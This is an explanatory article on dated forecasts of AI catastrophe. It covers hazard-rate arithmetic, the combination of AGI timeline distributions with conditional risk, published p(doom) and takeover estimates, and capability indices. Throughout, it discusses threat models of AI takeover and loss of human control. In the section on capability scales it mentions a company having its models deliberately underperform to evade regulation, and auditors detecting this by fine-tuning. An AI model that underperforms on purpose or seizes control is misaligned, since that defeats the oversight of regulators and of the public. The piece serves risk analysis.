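# Dated forecasts of AI catastrophe: combining risk at each capability level with AI timelines

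## What a dated risk forecast contains

A dated risk forecast gives, for each calendar year, the probability that a catastrophe from misaligned artificial intelligence (AI) will have happened by the end of that year. Forecasters build it from their estimates of how dangerous AI is at each level of ability and when each level will arrive. A misaligned AI is one that is trying to do something other than what the people it works for want. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano described the opposite property, alignment, on the podcast AXRP (2021) as an AI "trying to do what you want it to do". Because the definition depends on what the AI is trying to do, it excludes an AI that fails through incompetence and an AI that faithfully helps a terrorist.

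### Levels, milestones and arrival dates

A capability level is a stated degree of AI ability. It can be a score on a numerical scale, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results, or a milestone with a name and a definition. The AI Futures Project, which models the pace of AI development, uses two milestones in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026). The Automated Coder is the point at which companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than go without AI. Top-expert-dominating AI is AI that beats the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

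Small changes in a milestone's definition can move its forecast date by decades. In late 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), asking some about "high-level machine intelligence" and others about the full automation of labour. The two sound nearly the same to an outsider, but their median dates were more than 69 years apart, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). The gap persisted in the next round of the survey, in December 2024. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian business site Portfolio, gives that round's median dates as 2042 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2098 for the automation of every occupation. The survey team could not fully explain the difference.

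Forecasters express their uncertainty about when a milestone will arrive as a timeline distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible date. In *My AI Opinions*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives one for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI able to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs. He estimates a 25 percent chance that AGI arrives by 2027, 50 percent by 2034 and 75 percent by 2045, which leaves 25 percent for later dates or never. These figures assume no nuclear war and no international pause on AI research.

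Conditional risk is the probability of catastrophe given that AI reaches a stated capability level. It doesn't specify when AI will reach that level. Someone can think top-expert-dominating AI carries a 30 percent risk of catastrophe with no idea whether it will arrive in 2029 or 2060.

### From hazard to probability

To spread risk over time, a forecaster needs a hazard rate, which is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. Actuaries first used the idea to describe human mortality, and engineers later applied it to machine parts, according to IEEE's *Hazard Function*. NIST's handbook *Assessing Product Reliability* compares the rate to a speedometer reading, which can change from one instant to the next. The handbook reserves the term for things that can't be repaired, where only the first failure counts. Human extinction fits that description.

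The cumulative hazard, written H, is the hazard rate added up over a period. It leads to a probability in a few steps.

1. Cut the period into short slices. If the hazard rate in a slice is h and the slice lasts a time d, the chance of catastrophe in that slice is about h × d, and the chance of getting through it is about 1 − h × d.
2. Getting through the whole period means getting through every slice, so multiply these chances together.
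3. For a small number x, 1 − x is almost exactly e^(−x), where e is the constant 2.718... Replace each factor in the product accordingly.
4. Multiplying powers of e adds their exponents. The product becomes e raised to minus the sum of all the h × d, and that sum is H. The approximation disappears as the slices shrink.
5. The chance of no catastrophe is therefore e^(−H), and the chance of catastrophe is P = 1 − e^(−H).

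If the hazard is 1 percent a month for a year, H is 12 × 0.01 = 0.12, e^(−0.12) is about 0.887, and P is about 11 percent. Adding the monthly risks gives 12 percent, which is slightly too high because it counts catastrophes that an earlier one would have ruled out. The error grows over longer periods. Over ten years, addition gives an impossible 120 percent, while the formula gives about 70 percent. With a constant hazard, the NIST formula for the median time to failure is 0.693 divided by the rate, so the chance of catastrophe reaches 50 percent after about 69 months, a little under six years.

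The AI Futures Project suggests that the US government might one day require AI companies to stay under a monthly ceiling on existential risk, and works through an example. Suppose that assessors expect 18 months between the Automated Coder and top-expert-dominating AI at full speed, with a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and that regulation could lower that chance to about 40 percent. With three leading companies, the group says, that comes to an average of roughly 1 percent a month for each company. This checks out, since a 40 percent probability corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.51, and sharing it among three companies over 18 months gives each about 0.95 percent a month. (Regulation would probably stretch the 18 months, and spreading the same total over more months would lower the ceiling.) Going from 75 to 40 percent cuts the probability by about half and the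 cumulative hazard by nearly two thirds, from 1.39 to 0.51.

The group's example uses one average rate, though the group acknowledges that risk may be lower early in the period than later. Some of the risk may also come from moving to a new capability level, however long the move takes, while the rest builds up month by month. The formula still holds in both cases because it depends only on the total H.

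### Undated, event-indexed and calendar forecasts

Most of the figures in public debate, such as "a 20 percent chance of doom", carry no date. Such a figure is called a "p(doom)". The best-known survey question also sets no date. It asks AI researchers for the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. In the 2023 survey the median answer was 5 percent and the mean 16.2 percent, figures that *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) uses as its baseline. Portfolio reports that the median had risen to 10 percent in the December 2024 round. The 2023 survey also included a version limited to the next 100 years, and its mean, which *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites, was 14.4 percent. The two means may be close because researchers expect nearly all the risk to fall within a century,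 but it is at least as likely that many of them gave the same rough figure whatever the horizon. Grace and colleagues, who ran the survey, warn that changes in wording moved answers to other questions by large amounts.

An event-indexed forecast starts the clock at a milestone instead of a date. Christiano's essay *My views on "doom"* (2023) is the standard example. He starts from "powerful AI", by which he means AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and two of his three headline figures cover the ten years after people build it. The full breakdown, as *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* reproduces it, is this:

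| Outcome | Total | Parts |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% from AI that humans build; 7% from smarter AI that those systems build in turn |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% through AI takeover; 9% from other causes, such as more destructive war or terrorism |
| Humanity has irreversibly messed up its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover; 9% deaths without takeover; 15% other failures, such as a permanent dystopia |

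Christiano uses "most humans" to mean more than half. The takeover figure has no explicit time limit, though he said in the comments below the essay that almost all of that probability falls within the ten years. He asked readers to treat the numbers as having half a significant figure, since he might say 50 percent one day and 33 or 66 on another. He described only the 15 percent as related to his own work.

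The ten years covered by this table start when powerful AI arrives, so the table gives no figure for a calendar year such as 2035. They run to 2040 if powerful AI arrives in 2030, and to 2060 if it arrives in 2050. The table also doesn't show when a forecaster expects powerful AI to arrive, so it can miss an important change of view. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported Christiano's statement in September 2026 that he now saw "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He may think powerful AI is more dangerous than he did in 2023, or he may think it is closer. If he only thinks it is closer, every number in the table could stay the same.

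A calendar forecast fixes the end date. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10 percent. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes him correctly in the body, but the summary at the top gives the period as "this decade", which ends several years sooner. A 10 percent risk over a third of the time requires about three times the hazard rate. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, that same month called 10 percent within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate", but also said that nobody knows how to estimate it. Spread evenly over ten years, a 10 percent risk is a hazard of about 0.09 percent a month,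 less than a tenth of the ceiling in the AI Futures Project's example. The two figures are compatible because the project's ceiling applies to the most dangerous months and to takeover, which people might survive.

### What counts as the catastrophe

Extinction is the narrowest definition in common use. Forecasters also ask about the death of at least a tenth of humanity (around 800 million people), usually within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments, put a question of this kind to experts in spring 2026, according to a Bloomberg article carried by the Greek site Insider.gr. The time limit excludes a slow decline in population. Sudden extinction would also count as the death of a tenth of humanity, so a consistent forecaster must give the broader event at least as high a probability.

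Irreversible loss of human control differs in kind from the other events and is hard to rank against them. AI systems could take control and leave people alive, while a war fought with AI-designed weapons could kill a tenth of humanity and leave the survivors in charge. Christiano gives a 22 percent chance of takeover, a 20 percent chance that most people die, and only an 11 percent chance of both within his ten years, which implies a 31 percent chance of at least one.

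A broader definition of catastrophe gives a higher estimate, sometimes more than twice as high. Alexander gives a 20 percent chance that the first AIs able to eliminate humanity will want to, given current safety efforts. If they do not, he gives a 30 percent chance of some other permanent loss of human potential, such as an abhorrent regime backed by aligned AI. The total is 44 percent, close to Christiano's 46. Yet *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists Christiano's 46 percent in the same column as Hinton's 10 to 20 percent and the below 0.01 percent of the AI researcher Yann LeCun. It does caution that "doom" can mean extinction, existential catastrophe or permanent disempowerment. That caution deserves more space than the column, because only 22 of Christiano's 46 points come from AI takeover, and 22 percent is the figure to use for the risk from misaligned AI.

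A panel of 272 experts convened by MIT used a loose definition of catastrophe that included anything causing more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that the panel judged 18 of 24 categories of AI risk more than 10 percent likely to reach that threshold by 2030. The same article mentions an earlier tournament that put the chance of human extinction from AI this century near 3 percent. These estimates can both be right, because a bad hurricane season can cause $100 billion in losses and many of the 24 categories involve no misaligned AI.

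The definition of catastrophe affects the date of a forecast as well as its probability. Deaths can be counted, but there is no agreed moment at which control is lost. The AI Futures Project acknowledges in a footnote that one could date it to when a chief executive can no longer switch off the company's data centre or to when a billion people are dead, and governments may have lost the power to intervene long before the latter. On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander uses a "point of no return", after which humans would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. He gives a 50% chance that this point comes within ten years of AGI and a 25% chance that it takes more than 50 years. A forecast of deaths by 2040 and a forecast of lost control by 2040 could therefore give very different probabilities while describing the same expected future.

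### Why forecasters want a calendar date, and what it costs

People who plan safety research need to know when the risk will arise. A programme that takes ten years to produce results makes sense if the point of no return comes around 2040, roughly when it comes in Alexander's most likely scenario, but does almost nothing if it comes in 2029. His 20 percent risk estimate has no date attached, so it is compatible with either.

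A forecast without dates can miss the benefit of a policy that delays catastrophe. Alexander sees about a 40 percent chance that the United States and China agree to a well-designed pause in time, and he asks whether he should cut his p(doom) from 20 percent to 12. He decides against it, partly because he thinks a pause would mostly delay the danger, perhaps for centuries, and "p(doom) calculations don't give points for delay". A calendar forecast would show the delay as a curve that stays low for decades longer. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) asks how much existential risk a benevolent planner would accept in return for faster economic growth. Dates matter here too, because the gains from growth accumulate year by year, and the planner needs to know how many years of them to expect before a possible catastrophe.

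A date also lets others partly check a forecast, because it sets a time by which the event either has or hasn't happened. If 2036 passes without a catastrophe, someone who said 60 percent by then will have given the actual outcome a 40 percent chance, and someone who said 10 percent will have given it 90, so the evidence favours the second forecaster by 2.25 to 1. Between forecasts of 10 percent and 1 percent, it favours the lower figure by only 1.1 to 1. Reliability engineers face the same difficulty. According to the NIST handbook, the more reliable a product is, the harder it is to collect the failures needed to demonstrate its reliability. And if the forecast event is extinction, no one will be left to credit the forecasters who thought it likely. Dated forecasts are scored mostly on milestones and smaller events along the way.

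A dated forecast requires much more than an undated one. Christiano could answer his question without any view on when powerful AI would arrive, but to turn his 46 percent into a figure for 2035 he would need a timeline distribution and some idea of how the risk is spread over the ten years it covers. He would also need to make an assumption about what governments and companies do in the meantime, which can change the result a lot. His 15 percent for takeover by AI that humans build already allows for realistic attempts at prevention, and he thought the figure would be more like 50 percent with no effort to avoid it. Finally, the numbers for different years must be consistent, since the probability that something has happened by 2050 cannot be lower than the probability that it has happened by 2040. In their 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues had to remove answers from 196 AI researchers who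 broke that rule.

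## Combining arrival dates with conditional risk

A forecaster who has a timeline distribution and a conditional risk can combine them in one sum. Choose a year T. For each year a, up to and including T, in which the milestone might arrive, multiply three numbers, then add the products:

P(T) = Σ p(a) × r(a) × F(T − a), over all arrival years a up to T

P(T) is the probability that the catastrophe has happened by the end of year T. p(a) is the probability that the milestone arrives in year a, taken from the timeline distribution. r(a) is the conditional risk, the probability that a catastrophe ever follows if the milestone arrives in year a. F(T − a) is the share of those catastrophes that happen within T − a years of arrival, which rises from near zero to 1 as T − a grows.

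Each product is the chance that AI reaches the milestone in year a and causes a catastrophe by year T. AI can first reach the milestone in only one year, so adding the products counts nothing twice. The sum leaves out any catastrophe that happens before AI reaches the milestone, which is a reason to choose a milestone low enough that AI below it poses little risk.

Forecasters often don't state F. Christiano's remark that almost all of his takeover probability falls within ten years of powerful AI implies that F(10) is close to 1. It doesn't determine F(1), which matters a great deal for estimating the risk in the year after arrival.

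Both r and F can be calculated from a hazard rate. If H is the cumulative hazard over the first s years after arrival, then r × F(s) = 1 − e^(−H). With a constant hazard, H would grow without limit and r would be 100 percent, so a lower r implies that the hazard eventually fades, perhaps because people learn to control the AI. Suppose the hazard starts at 1 percent a month and halves every year. H then approaches 0.173, which gives a conditional risk of about 16 percent, with 52 percent of that risk in the first year and 88 percent in the first three.

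### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Half of the catastrophes fall in the same period as the arrival and half in the next.

| Arrival | Probability of arrival | Conditional risk | Catastrophe ever | By end of 2030 | By end of 2035 | By end of 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–30 | 30% | 40% | 12% | 6% | 12% | 12% |
| 2031–35 | 25% | 30% | 7.5% | 0 | 3.75% | 7.5% |
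| 2036–50 | 25% | 20% | 5% | 0 | 0 | 2.5% |
| After 2050 | 20% | 10% | 2% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 100% | 26.5% on average | 26.5% | 6% | 15.75% | 22% |

The remaining 4.5 points fall after 2050. If no catastrophe has happened by the start of 2031, the chance of one in the next five years is 10.4 percent (9.75 points out of the 94 that remain). The average annual hazard is about 1.5 percent in 2027–30, 2.2 percent in 2031–35 and 0.5 percent in 2036–50. It peaks in the early 2030s, when delayed catastrophes from the earliest arrivals overlap with quick ones from the next group.

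Conditional risk falls with the arrival date in this example because, among other reasons, a later arrival leaves more time for safety research. A forecaster in a hurry might ignore this and apply the average, 26.5 percent, to every period:

| Conditional risk | By end of 2030 | By end of 2035 | By end of 2050 | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls from 40% to 10% | 6% | 15.75% | 22% | 26.5% |
| 26.5% for every arrival date | 4.0% | 11.3% | 17.9% | 26.5% |

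Treating danger as independent of the date leaves the eventual total risk the same but moves it later. By 2035, more than half of the total has accumulated in the top row, compared with about 42 percent in the bottom row.

Let A be the arrival year, treated as a random variable. The correct P(T) is the average of r(A) × F(T − A), where F is zero if A is later than T. The shortcut multiplies the average of r by the average of F. The correct figure minus the shortcut's figure is exactly the covariance of r and F, a measure of how far they rise and fall together. Early arrivals have a large F because more time has passed since arrival, so if they also have a large r, the covariance is positive and the shortcut gives too low a figure. If later arrivals were more dangerous, the shortcut would give too high a figure. As T moves far into the future, F approaches 1 for every arrival date and the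 error disappears, so it does not show up in undated forecasts.

The two versions also give different results if 2035 ends without the milestone. Later arrival dates account for 45 points of the original arrival probability and 7 points of the original catastrophe risk. When risk varies with arrival date, the eventual risk therefore drops from 26.5 percent to 15.6 percent (7/45). With the constant figure, it stays at 26.5 percent.

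### A forecasting thread from 2022

In mid-September 2022, the forecaster Eli Lifland, now at the AI Futures Project, asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum how their estimate of AI risk varied with the arrival date of AGI. In *Forecasting thread*, Lifland (2022) wrote that he knew of no earlier survey on the question. He also gave his own answer, which listed his probability that AGI would arrive in each of five periods and the risk of existential catastrophe if it did. Multiplying the two figures for each period and adding the results gives 50.45 percent. The last two columns below show the dated curves implied by his answer, one assuming that any catastrophe immediately follows AGI's arrival and the other using the half-and-half delay from the worked example.

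| Arrival of AGI | Probability of arrival | Conditional risk | Product | Cumulative, no delay | Cumulative, half delayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 1% | 65% | 0.65% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| 2025 to 2030 | 8% | 60% | 4.8% | 5.5% | 3.1% |
| 2030 to 2040 | 28% | 55% | 15.4% | 20.9% | 13.2% |
| 2040 to 2060 | 25% | 50% | 12.5% | 33.4% | 27.1% |
| After 2060 | 38% | 45% | 17.1% | 50.5% | 50.5% |

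Most of the risk in Lifland's 50 percent estimate was in the distant future. The estimate implied about a 3 to 5 percent chance of catastrophe by 2030, and a third of the total came from AGI arriving after 2060. The delay affects the 2040 figure more than the variation in conditional risk does. Removing the delay raises that figure by nearly 8 percentage points, while replacing Lifland's five conditional risks with their average lowers it by only 1.5.

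Lifland started from his overall estimate of about 50 percent and then "very roughly" translated his intuitions into numbers for each period, so the close match between that estimate and the sum of 50.45 percent shows little more than that his answers are consistent. Other participants' answers varied widely. For arrival before 2025, they ranged from 3 percent to at least the 65 percent that Lifland gave.

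A commenter asked whether Lifland's numbers ruled out a misaligned AGI that arrives without causing a catastrophe. Lifland said he had not meant this, and that the first misaligned AGI might not be capable enough to cause one, particularly under a weak definition of AGI. In the formula, that is a reason to expect a long delay.

Three weeks later the forecasting platform Metaculus opened a question on the same subject, *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on* (2022). In November 2025 its forecast of the risk was 50 percent if AGI arrives in 2025–29, 28 percent for the 2030s, 16 percent for 2040–59 and 15 percent for 2060–99. The risk falls much more steeply with later arrival than in Lifland's forecast, where the risk for the late 2020s is about 1.3 times the risk after 2060. On Metaculus that ratio is more than 3.

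### Current timeline forecasts

The AI Futures Project publishes the method behind its dates. Its preferred input is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. The simplest model in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo's median inputs in August 2026 were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months for uplift minus 1, and an uplift of 20 at the Automated Coder. Growing from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. If current uplift is only 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as something like a lower bound, it takes 8.9 doublings and the date moves to April 2030. The project produces a timeline distribution by running many simulations of its full model with different parameter values.

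The forecasters then adjust that distribution by judgement. Brendan Halstead's version of the model gave a 70 percent chance that the Automated Coder would arrive by January 2030 and a nearly 90 percent chance by January 2035. He thought this was too confident, given what a model might miss, and lowered the figures to 60 and 80 percent.

On 5 November METR, a research nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, reported that AI development at Anthropic was running very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Five days later, and less than three months after making these forecasts, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their dates earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of them now think that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone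 than on the best human researchers without AI. Their estimates of the chance that top-expert-dominating AI arrives before 2028 range from 35 to 65 percent. Even their most aggressive August distribution had given less than a 4 percent chance to an AI-driven speed-up as large as the one they now infer from METR's report.

Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't check the estimate. Lifland and colleagues also tried several other extrapolations, which put the arrival of the Superhuman AI Researcher between February 2027 and mid-2028. Several of these methods use data from the same company, and the real uncertainty is wider than the spread of their results. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi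 thinks the new dates are a move in the right direction but puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

The project's dates have also moved both later and earlier. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since* gives Lifland's median for top-expert-dominating AI as 2033 in July 2025 and 2035 that November. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

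The Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) expects AGI much later, with a median of 2050, according to Lee's *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (2026). The Institute surveyed the panel between 20 April and 11 May 2026, well before METR's report, and defined AGI as outperforming a top-10-percent expert on 90 percent of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. The 2050 median assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, to which the panel gave a median probability of 80 percent, according to the Institute's June 2026 report. Metaculus forecasts fall in between. In early 2026 its forecasters gave a 25 percent chance of AGI by 2029 and 50 percent by 2033, according to TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026). By late July the platform's median was October 2032.

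Recent track records give some support to the earlier dates. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of actual AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months. These results are a reason to move the panel's 2050 date earlier, but 18 months of faster progress than expected is weak evidence about how hard the last steps to AGI will be.

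### One conditional risk, three timelines

Applying the same conditional risks to different timelines shows how much a dated forecast depends on the arrival date. The table uses the Metaculus risks for each period. None of the published forecasts covers every period, so some of the numbers in the timelines are invented. The early timeline gives a 50 percent chance of arrival before 2028, the middle of the AI Futures Project's range, and a further 30 percent for 2028–29. The middle timeline extends the two Metaculus figures. The late timeline gives a 40 percent chance of arrival by 2050, half of the Institute's 80 percent.

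| Arrival | Conditional risk | Early timeline | Middle timeline | Late timeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By end of 2029 | 50% | 80% | 25% | 5% |
| 2030–39 | 28% | 15% | 45% | 17% |
| 2040–59 | 16% | 5% | 20% | 28% |
| 2060–99 | 15% | 0 | 10% | 30% |
| 2100 or later, or never | none given | 0 | 0 | 20% |

With the half-and-half delay, the dated forecasts are these:

| Catastrophe by end of | Early timeline | Middle timeline | Late timeline |
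|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 20% | 6.3% | 1.3% |
| 2039 | 42% | 19% | 4.9% |
| 2059 | 45% | 27% | 9.5% |
| Ever, from arrivals before 2100 | 45% | 30% | 16% |

Three forecasters could agree on the risk from AGI at each arrival date and still differ more than eightfold on the risk by 2039. Their eventual totals differ less than threefold, and most of that difference comes from the steep fall in the Metaculus risk as the arrival date gets later. If the risk were 30 percent for every arrival date, the early and late timelines would give totals of 30 and 24 percent, and the whole gap would come from the late timeline's 20 percent chance of no AGI this century. The risks by 2039 would still be far apart, at 26 and 4 percent.

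These results show how sensitive the estimates are to their inputs. They are flawed as forecasts because the timelines refer to different milestones, the early one assumes that nobody slows development, and the Metaculus risks don't assume either those milestones or the absence of a slowdown.

### When the inputs describe different worlds

Multiplying a timeline by a conditional risk makes sense only if both rest on the same assumptions. The easiest assumption to overlook is whether AI progress will slow down. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues announced that their future dates would describe progress "as fast as is technically feasible". They acknowledged that their earlier documentation had implied that the dates allowed for slowdowns, while some of them had been assuming there would be none. The article giving their November dates calls for a substantial deliberate slowdown, but the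 dates assume there won't be one.

It is unclear whether either of Christiano's estimates of the chance of takeover by AI that humans build can be combined with those dates. His 15 percent may be for a case with some slowing down. His 50 percent is for a case with no effort at prevention, but companies can race and still do safety work.

An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose a slowdown has a 40 percent chance, Alexander's figure for a pause. Without a slowdown, the milestone has a 60 percent chance of arriving by 2030 and carries a 50 percent risk. With one, both figures are 20 percent. Ignoring any delay after arrival, the risk by 2030 is 30 percent without a slowdown and 4 percent with one, for a weighted average of 19.6 percent. A forecaster who multiplies the fast timeline by the slowdown risk gets 12 percent, which is wrong in both cases. Averaging the two timelines,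 averaging the two risks and multiplying the results gives 16.7 percent, which is still too low. If the milestone arrives by 2030, there was probably no slowdown, so the correct conditional risk for early arrival is 44.5 percent, not the overall average of 38 percent. Running the formula once for each policy and weighting the results by each policy's probability avoids these errors.

The same example shows why a conditional risk is a poor guide to the effect of a delay. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* explains the problem with an election. A forecast of how the economy will do if one party wins differs from an estimate of what that party's victory would cause, because the circumstances that produce the victory also affect the economy. Early arrival of AGI would likewise come with other facts, such as reckless companies or an unexpectedly easy technical problem, which a law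 postponing AGI by five years would not necessarily change. The plain conditional figure is right for a dated risk forecast, but a government that wants to know what a pause would achieve needs a causal estimate, and reading one off the Metaculus risks by period could mislead it badly.

Definitions cause a similar mismatch. The *State of AI Report 2026*, by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its predictions with "AGI 2027" but, as Lee points out, doesn't define AGI, so no conditional risk can be safely attached to that date. Even when AGI is defined, the word can cover milestones that are years apart. Metaculus estimates 28.7 months between the first weak AGI and the first superintelligence. Someone who multiplies the risk from superintelligence by the arrival probabilities for weak AGI, with no extra delay, places the whole risk curve more than two years too early. thezvi lists other events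 that people mean by "timelines", including the point of no return, a visible takeover and everyone's death. Each could be years from the next. A model that follows several milestones in turn can represent these gaps directly.

Precise definitions don't entirely solve this. In a discussion of *Broad timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a critic argued that vague milestones become less useful as they get closer. The reply conceded that the post's milestones could be reached at different times, but said that no crisp, verifiable ones would help work out when safety work must take effect. For that purpose, the arrival date matters less than the date of the catastrophe or the point of no return. An imprecise milestone therefore does limited damage if r and F refer to exactly the same one.

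The last common error is to replace the distribution with its median. In the worked example, the median arrival year is about 2034, with a conditional risk of 30 percent. Using that year alone gives no risk by 2030, compared with 6 percent in the full calculation, and 30 percent by 2050, compared with 22 percent. The two methods nearly agree for 2035, at 15 and 15.75 percent, so a forecaster who checked only that year would miss the error. A headline year may also not be the median. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues later added a note to *AI 2027* (2025) saying that 2027 had been their most likely single year, while their medians were somewhat later.

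Combining a panel's typical date with its typical risk makes the same mistake across people, because it ignores any link between their timelines and their risk estimates. Suppose one forecaster gives AGI an 80 percent chance of arriving by 2035 and a 50 percent chance of causing catastrophe if it does, and another gives 20 and 10 percent. Their forecasts of catastrophe by 2035 are 40 and 2 percent, which average 21 percent. Averaging their inputs first gives 50 percent times 30 percent, or 15 percent. The error shrinks if people who expect AGI soon are no more worried about it than anyone else, but outsiders can't check this if the panel publishes only its medians.

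## Risk as a function of capability level

A risk curve gives a probability of catastrophe, or a hazard, for every capability level. It therefore shows how the danger builds up on the way to a milestone, which a conditional risk for that milestone alone does not. The same curve can rest on two different ideas of how AI becomes dangerous, and they lead to different forecasts when progress stops being steady.

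### A threshold, or a hazard for every gain

On the threshold reading, catastrophe becomes possible at one fixed level of capability, but nobody knows which. Below that level AI is too weak to take over, whatever it wants. Above it, a takeover follows with some probability q. If c is the level AI has reached and G(c) is the probability that the dangerous level lies at or below c, the risk is

P(c) = q × G(c)

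Scott Alexander estimates a 20 percent chance that the first AIs able to eliminate humanity will want to do so. He is estimating something close to q, but his estimate leaves open how capable those AIs have to be.

On the incremental reading, each unit of capability gained carries its own hazard, b(c), just as each month does in the formula for cumulative hazard. Adding up b over all the units gained gives H, and the risk is again 1 − e^(−H).

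As long as AI advances steadily, nobody can distinguish the threshold reading from the incremental reading using the risk curve alone. Suppose that capability runs from 0 to 1, that the dangerous level is equally likely to be anywhere in that range, and that q is 50 percent. The threshold reading then gives a 25 percent risk by the halfway point and 50 percent by the top. The incremental reading can give exactly the same figures, with a hazard per unit of capability that rises from 0.5 at the bottom to 1 at the top.

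If a treaty or a stall in research keeps AI at one level for five years, the risk over those years is zero on the incremental reading, because capability does not increase. On the threshold reading, the risk depends on whether AI has already passed the dangerous level. If there is a 40 percent chance that it has, and the hazard of takeover past that level is 2 percent a month, the risk is 8.5 percent in the first year and 28 percent over all five.

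Each month without a takeover is also evidence that AI has not passed the dangerous level. After five years without one, the chance that it has falls from 40 to about 17 percent, and the risk for the sixth year is 3.6 percent. But if the dangerous level exists, it is now more likely to lie ahead, so the next advance looks about 1.4 times as risky as it did before the halt. On the incremental reading, five years without a takeover do not change the estimated risk of the next advance.

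This disagreement arises only if a takeover can come some time after AI passes the dangerous level. If it came immediately or never, both readings would give no risk to a world that has halted AI progress. The readings also differ when several companies reach the same level at different times. On the incremental reading, three companies that climb through the same range one after another incur the hazard three times. On the threshold reading, the dangerous level is a property of the technology and is the same for every company, so the first company's uneventful year at a level is some evidence that the level is safe for the second.

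### Choosing a scale

Both readings need a scale for c. Milestones have the clearest meaning, but they don't show how far apart they are. To measure the distance, the economist Li Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) defines an index set to 0 for the Automated Coder and to 1 for top-expert-dominating AI, but no current test can place a model on it.

An advantage of the Epoch Capabilities Index is that Epoch can compute it for existing models. The AI Futures Project suggests that regulators use a similar index, with some private benchmarks so that companies can't train their models for the tests, and perhaps with more weight on the ability to automate AI research. A company might deliberately make its models underperform to avoid stricter rules, but the project thinks auditors could probably catch this, for instance by fine-tuning the models on research tasks to bring out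 what they can do.

The index's units are the weak point. Epoch assumes that a model's benchmark score follows an S-shaped curve in the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) points out that this assumed curve determines how big a gain counts as one unit. He argues that the resulting numbers rank models well but can't show that two equal gains in points are equal gains in ability. The zero and the size of a point are also conventions. Epoch first gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a score of 2.7 and now gives it 150. A hazard "per point" is therefore undefined unless the forecaster specifies the edition of the index.

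METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, that an AI completes half the time. Hours have a true zero, but they are an odd measure of ability. Lewis notes that if capability were proportional to the horizon, the step from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be a bigger advance than all progress up to Opus 4.5.

Changing the capability scale doesn't change the cumulative hazard up to any particular model, as long as the forecaster redraws the risk curve for the new scale. Stretching part of the scale spreads the same hazard over more units, but AI crosses those units correspondingly faster. The choice of scale matters when a forecaster assumes a simple shape for the curve, such as equal hazard per unit. For example, time horizons from 1 hour to 16 hours span four doublings. Equal hazard per doubling and equal hazard per hour could both seem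 neutral, but the first puts 25 percent of the total in the last doubling and the second puts 53 percent there.

### Scales that run out

Estimating risk at dangerous capability levels requires a capability measure that extends to those levels. Since 8 May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has included a warning that measurements above 16 hours "are unreliable with our current task suite". Nearly all the information about a model's horizon comes from tasks near its limit, and METR had few long tasks. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* gives the example of Opus 4.6, which succeeded on 98 percent of the 82 tasks that take people under four minutes. Those tasks provide almost no information about a horizon of many hours. A METR employee replied that the model's real horizon was beyond what the suite could measure accurately.

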